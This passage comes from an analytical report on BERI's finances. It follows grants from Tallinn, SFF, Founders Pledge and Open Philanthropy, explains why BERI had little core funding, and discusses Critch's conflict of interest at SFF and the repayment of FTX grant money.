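| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Collaboration with the initiative | $333,000 |
| Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's work on AI governance | Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Oxford institute | $253,000 |
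| CHAI collaboration | CHAI collaboration | $248,000 |
| Machine learning research engineer programme | "General support" of BERI | $247,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Collaboration with the centre | $37,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,596,000** |

Two of the matches, for the governance researchers and the engineers, were made partly by elimination. But the totals match exactly, so Founders Pledge was very likely passing on only Tallinn's money. Its grants for 2020 ($20,000) and 2022 ($318,000) also match Tallinn's SFF grants. The figures differ in 2023, when Founders Pledge reported $881,000 for three projects to which Tallinn had given $1,250,000. The rest may have arrived in 2024, when Founders Pledge gave BERI another $371,000.

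A reader who combined these sources without checking could count the same $1.6 million three times, as separate donations from Tallinn, SFF and Founders Pledge, and get a total of $4.8 million.

The rest of 2021 is harder to trace. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation described its $703,000 only as "public safety". That sum is large enough to include both McCaleb's grants and the $210,000 that Open Philanthropy had recommended for stipends at Stanford, but nothing in the filing confirms that it does. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) also lists $60,000 for the Stanford initiative, paid through BERI, which has no obvious source among Grantable's four funders. Those four gave $2.34 million in total, about five sixths of BERI's revenue that year.

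The problem extends beyond 2021. Four organisations that mostly pass on other people's money (the three largest above and the National Philanthropic Trust) account for 96% of the grants to BERI that Grantable found for 2020 to 2024.

### What the large donors paid for

By the end of 2023, Tallinn had given BERI another $2.04 million through SFF, bringing his total to over $9 million, or over $10.6 million if Bernath's figure left out the earlier SFF grants. Open Philanthropy had awarded it at least $2.12 million more, for a total of over $5.4 million.

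Almost all of the SFF money was for particular groups. The totals below include $298,000 from McCaleb and $252,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

| Purpose of SFF's grants to BERI, 2020–2023 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| CHAI | $1,544,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, including the Centre for the Governance of AI | $765,000 |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley | $522,000 |
| MATS, including its London branch | $442,000 |
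| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $347,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $263,000 |
| Three other university groups | $259,000 |
| BERI itself | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,202,000** |

The CHAI figure includes the $247,000 that SFF's table lists as general support for BERI. CHAI (2020) announced the same grant as money for its collaboration with BERI, and Founders Pledge's filing lists its purpose as a programme for research engineers, which also sounds like CHAI's. Despite the label, BERI was therefore probably not free to spend the money on its own staff.

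Open Philanthropy's main awards follow a similar pattern:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| July 2017 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI | $403,890 |
| January 2019 | Engineers for CHAI | $250,000 |
| November 2019 | CHAI, over two years | $705,000 |
| January 2020 | General support | $150,000 |
| May 2021 | Stanford summer fellowships | $210,000 |
| March 2022 | Kevin Esvelt's research group at MIT | $100,000 |
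| April 2022 | AI standards | $210,000 |
| June 2022 | Stanford summer fellowships | $400,000 |
| June 2022 | Data and methods for aligning language models | $40,000 |
| 2022 | General support | $100,000 |
| November 2022 | MATS | $2,047,268 |
| October 2023 | University collaborations | $70,000 |

The list is incomplete. The awards up to mid-2022 total about $2.6 million, well short of the $3.3 million in the EA Forum entry. Open Philanthropy also supported Esvelt's group through BERI in November 2021, for example, and recommended $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group.

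Up to the November 2019 award, BERI's work for Open Philanthropy mostly concerned CHAI. By 2022 the awards covered a much wider range. Funding for Esvelt's group came under Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, and another award funded a language-model project under Samuel Bowman of New York University. The $400,000 for Stanford was almost double the previous year's amount for the same fellowships.

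MATS received more than any of these, but its known awards don't cover its costs. Open Philanthropy's $2.05 million and the $442,000 through SFF add up to about two thirds of what BERI spent on MATS in 2023 alone. Much of the rest probably came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose grants were $703,000 in 2021, $5.17 million in 2022 and $4.81 million in 2023, according to Grantable. Good Ventures' 2024 filing lists another $237,000 for MATS. Open Philanthropy also funded work on AI standards again in 2024, giving BERI $713,000 to analyse them and develop ways of managing AI risk.

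### Appeals to the public

BERI also asked ordinary donors for money. According to CHAI, it received over $46,000 on 1 December 2020, which was Giving Tuesday, an annual day for charitable donations. In an appeal on its blog from around the same time, BERI listed $250,000 for hiring contracted researchers, much the same kind of help it had offered since 2017. The Giving Tuesday donations would have covered less than a fifth of the $250,000.

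The $46,000 was about 2% of BERI's revenue in 2020, and the SFF grant that CHAI announced alongside it was more than five times as large. But small donations can be more useful for their size because they usually come with fewer conditions. Network for Good, which processes online donations, passed on $7,523 to BERI in 2020 and $15,578 in 2021, and marked both sums as unrestricted. With no conditions, $46,000 would have covered most of a year's pay at the bottom of the range BERI later offered its deputy director.

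By 2023 BERI was spending almost nothing on fundraising. The return on Siviq lists $3,624 of fundraising costs, all for pay and payroll tax and none for professional fundraisers. That is equivalent to little more than a week of the executive director's time. Such low spending makes sense for a charity with a few very large funders, though it also left BERI dependent on them for its own running costs.

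### Why core funding was scarce

At the end of 2023, only $0.70 million of BERI's $6.12 million in net assets was unrestricted, because little of the grant money was for BERI's general use. Of the $4.2 million from SFF, only $60,000 was plainly for BERI itself. Open Philanthropy's general support and the core part of its 2017 award totalled $412,490, or about 9% of the awards listed above. Its general support in 2022 was the first since January 2020. The $70,000 in 2023 was for BERI's university programme as a whole, but BERI was to use it to take on more groups in 2024, which would also add to the core staff's work.

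Donors had an understandable reason to prefer funding projects. Someone who wants CHAI to have another engineer can pay for that, whereas the value of BERI's payroll and accounting is spread over dozens of groups. But an engineer employed by BERI still needs someone to write the contract and run the payroll. If every donor pays only for the engineer, BERI has to find the money for that work elsewhere.

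BERI may have had even less than $0.70 million to spend on its core staff. US charities usually treat equipment as unrestricted once it is in use, even if a donor bought it for one project. If the unrestricted total included all $558,739 of BERI's equipment, only about $138,000 was left for other purposes, enough for less than five months of management costs without the returned grants. If it included none of the equipment, BERI had enough for almost two years.

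BERI also earned $279,826 from programme services and $111,294 from investments in 2023, according to Siviq. Together these slightly exceeded its management costs, excluding the returned grants. But the return does not give the cost of providing those services, so the amount left for core staff could have been much smaller.

Core funding has since become easier to find, at least from these donors. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $549,000 in general support for BERI, about nine times the 2023 grant. That total was made up of $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

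### Critch's roles at SFF and BERI

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Critch established the fund with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method for choosing grants. Critch was also the unpaid chair of BERI's board and a researcher at CHAI, which received over a third of SFF's money for BERI. In 2021 SFF recommended a separate grant of $898,000 to UC Berkeley for Critch's work at CHAI.

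This is a serious conflict of interest even if every grant was a good one, because other applicants were competing with a charity whose chair had set up the process for awarding the grants. Critch had also advised Tallinn on grants.

The main safeguard at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is that independent assessors, whose membership changes regularly, recommend the grants. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains the method. Each assessor estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and can revise the estimates after discussing them with the others. The funder decides how much weight to give each assessor, and software calculates the grants from the estimates and weights. In 2025 the funder could also adjust the final amounts. SFF also used numbers from both funders and assessors in its second round of 2023.

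This makes it hard for one person to decide a grant alone, and Tallinn surely knew about Critch's position at BERI. But this does less to reassure other applicants, because someone who helps design a process and knows the funder well can have influence without scoring any applications. An obvious extra safeguard would be to keep Critch out of any discussion of BERI or CHAI, but SFF's general description of its process includes no such rule.

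BERI says its bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy. In the 2023 return on Siviq, BERI reports yearly disclosures of possible conflicts and counts two of its three voting board members as independent. These measures make it harder for a board member to misuse BERI's money, but they have little bearing on whether SFF should have given BERI the money.

The grants show little sign of favouritism towards BERI as an organisation. Although SFF's founder was its chair, BERI received only $60,000 in general support over four years. The money for CHAI is harder to judge, because CHAI was a leading AI safety group and could have won large grants without Critch.

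### The FTX money

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, within months of the Future Fund's $100,000 grant to BERI. The lawyers and advisers handling the bankruptcy then tried to recover donations to repay the people FTX owed. These demands, which charities called clawbacks, could apply even to money a charity had already spent.

BERI later published the outcome of settlement proceedings for returning its FTX funds. It shared the news on the EA Forum because many readers had also received FTX money and might face clawbacks. The only reader to comment thought returning the money was right ethically and strategically. A settlement also had a practical advantage over sending the money back to the Future Fund, because the money went to the people responsible for repaying FTX's creditors.

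Other recipients made similar decisions. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported in September that Stanford planned to return its FTX gifts in full. According to *Habryka's Quick takes*, Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, asked a court to approve a settlement for all $22.5 million it had received in 2022. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another organisation. The two organisations each agreed to repay half, minus legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024.

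The $389,745 "return of grant funds" in BERI's 2023 tax return could be its FTX repayment. The timing fits, because the FTX estate was negotiating with other recipients that year. It would also be natural to record a legal settlement unrelated to any current project under management costs.

The amount, $389,745, doesn't fit nearly as well. It is almost four times the one FTX grant in the July 2022 totals. For all of it to be FTX money, BERI must have received about $290,000 more from FTX, perhaps later in 2022 or through another organisation. Charities also refund grants for ordinary reasons, such as a project ending early, and an uneven sum like this could easily be what was left of one or more grants. The return on Siviq doesn't name the recipient, but the line may well include the FTX repayment.

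If BERI had already spent the FTX money, it would have had to repay it from unrestricted funds, as GiveWell did. Repaying $389,745 would have taken more than half of BERI's unrestricted reserve at the start of 2023. That reserve fell by only $27,516 over the year, so BERI either still had the FTX money or had enough other unrestricted income to replace it.
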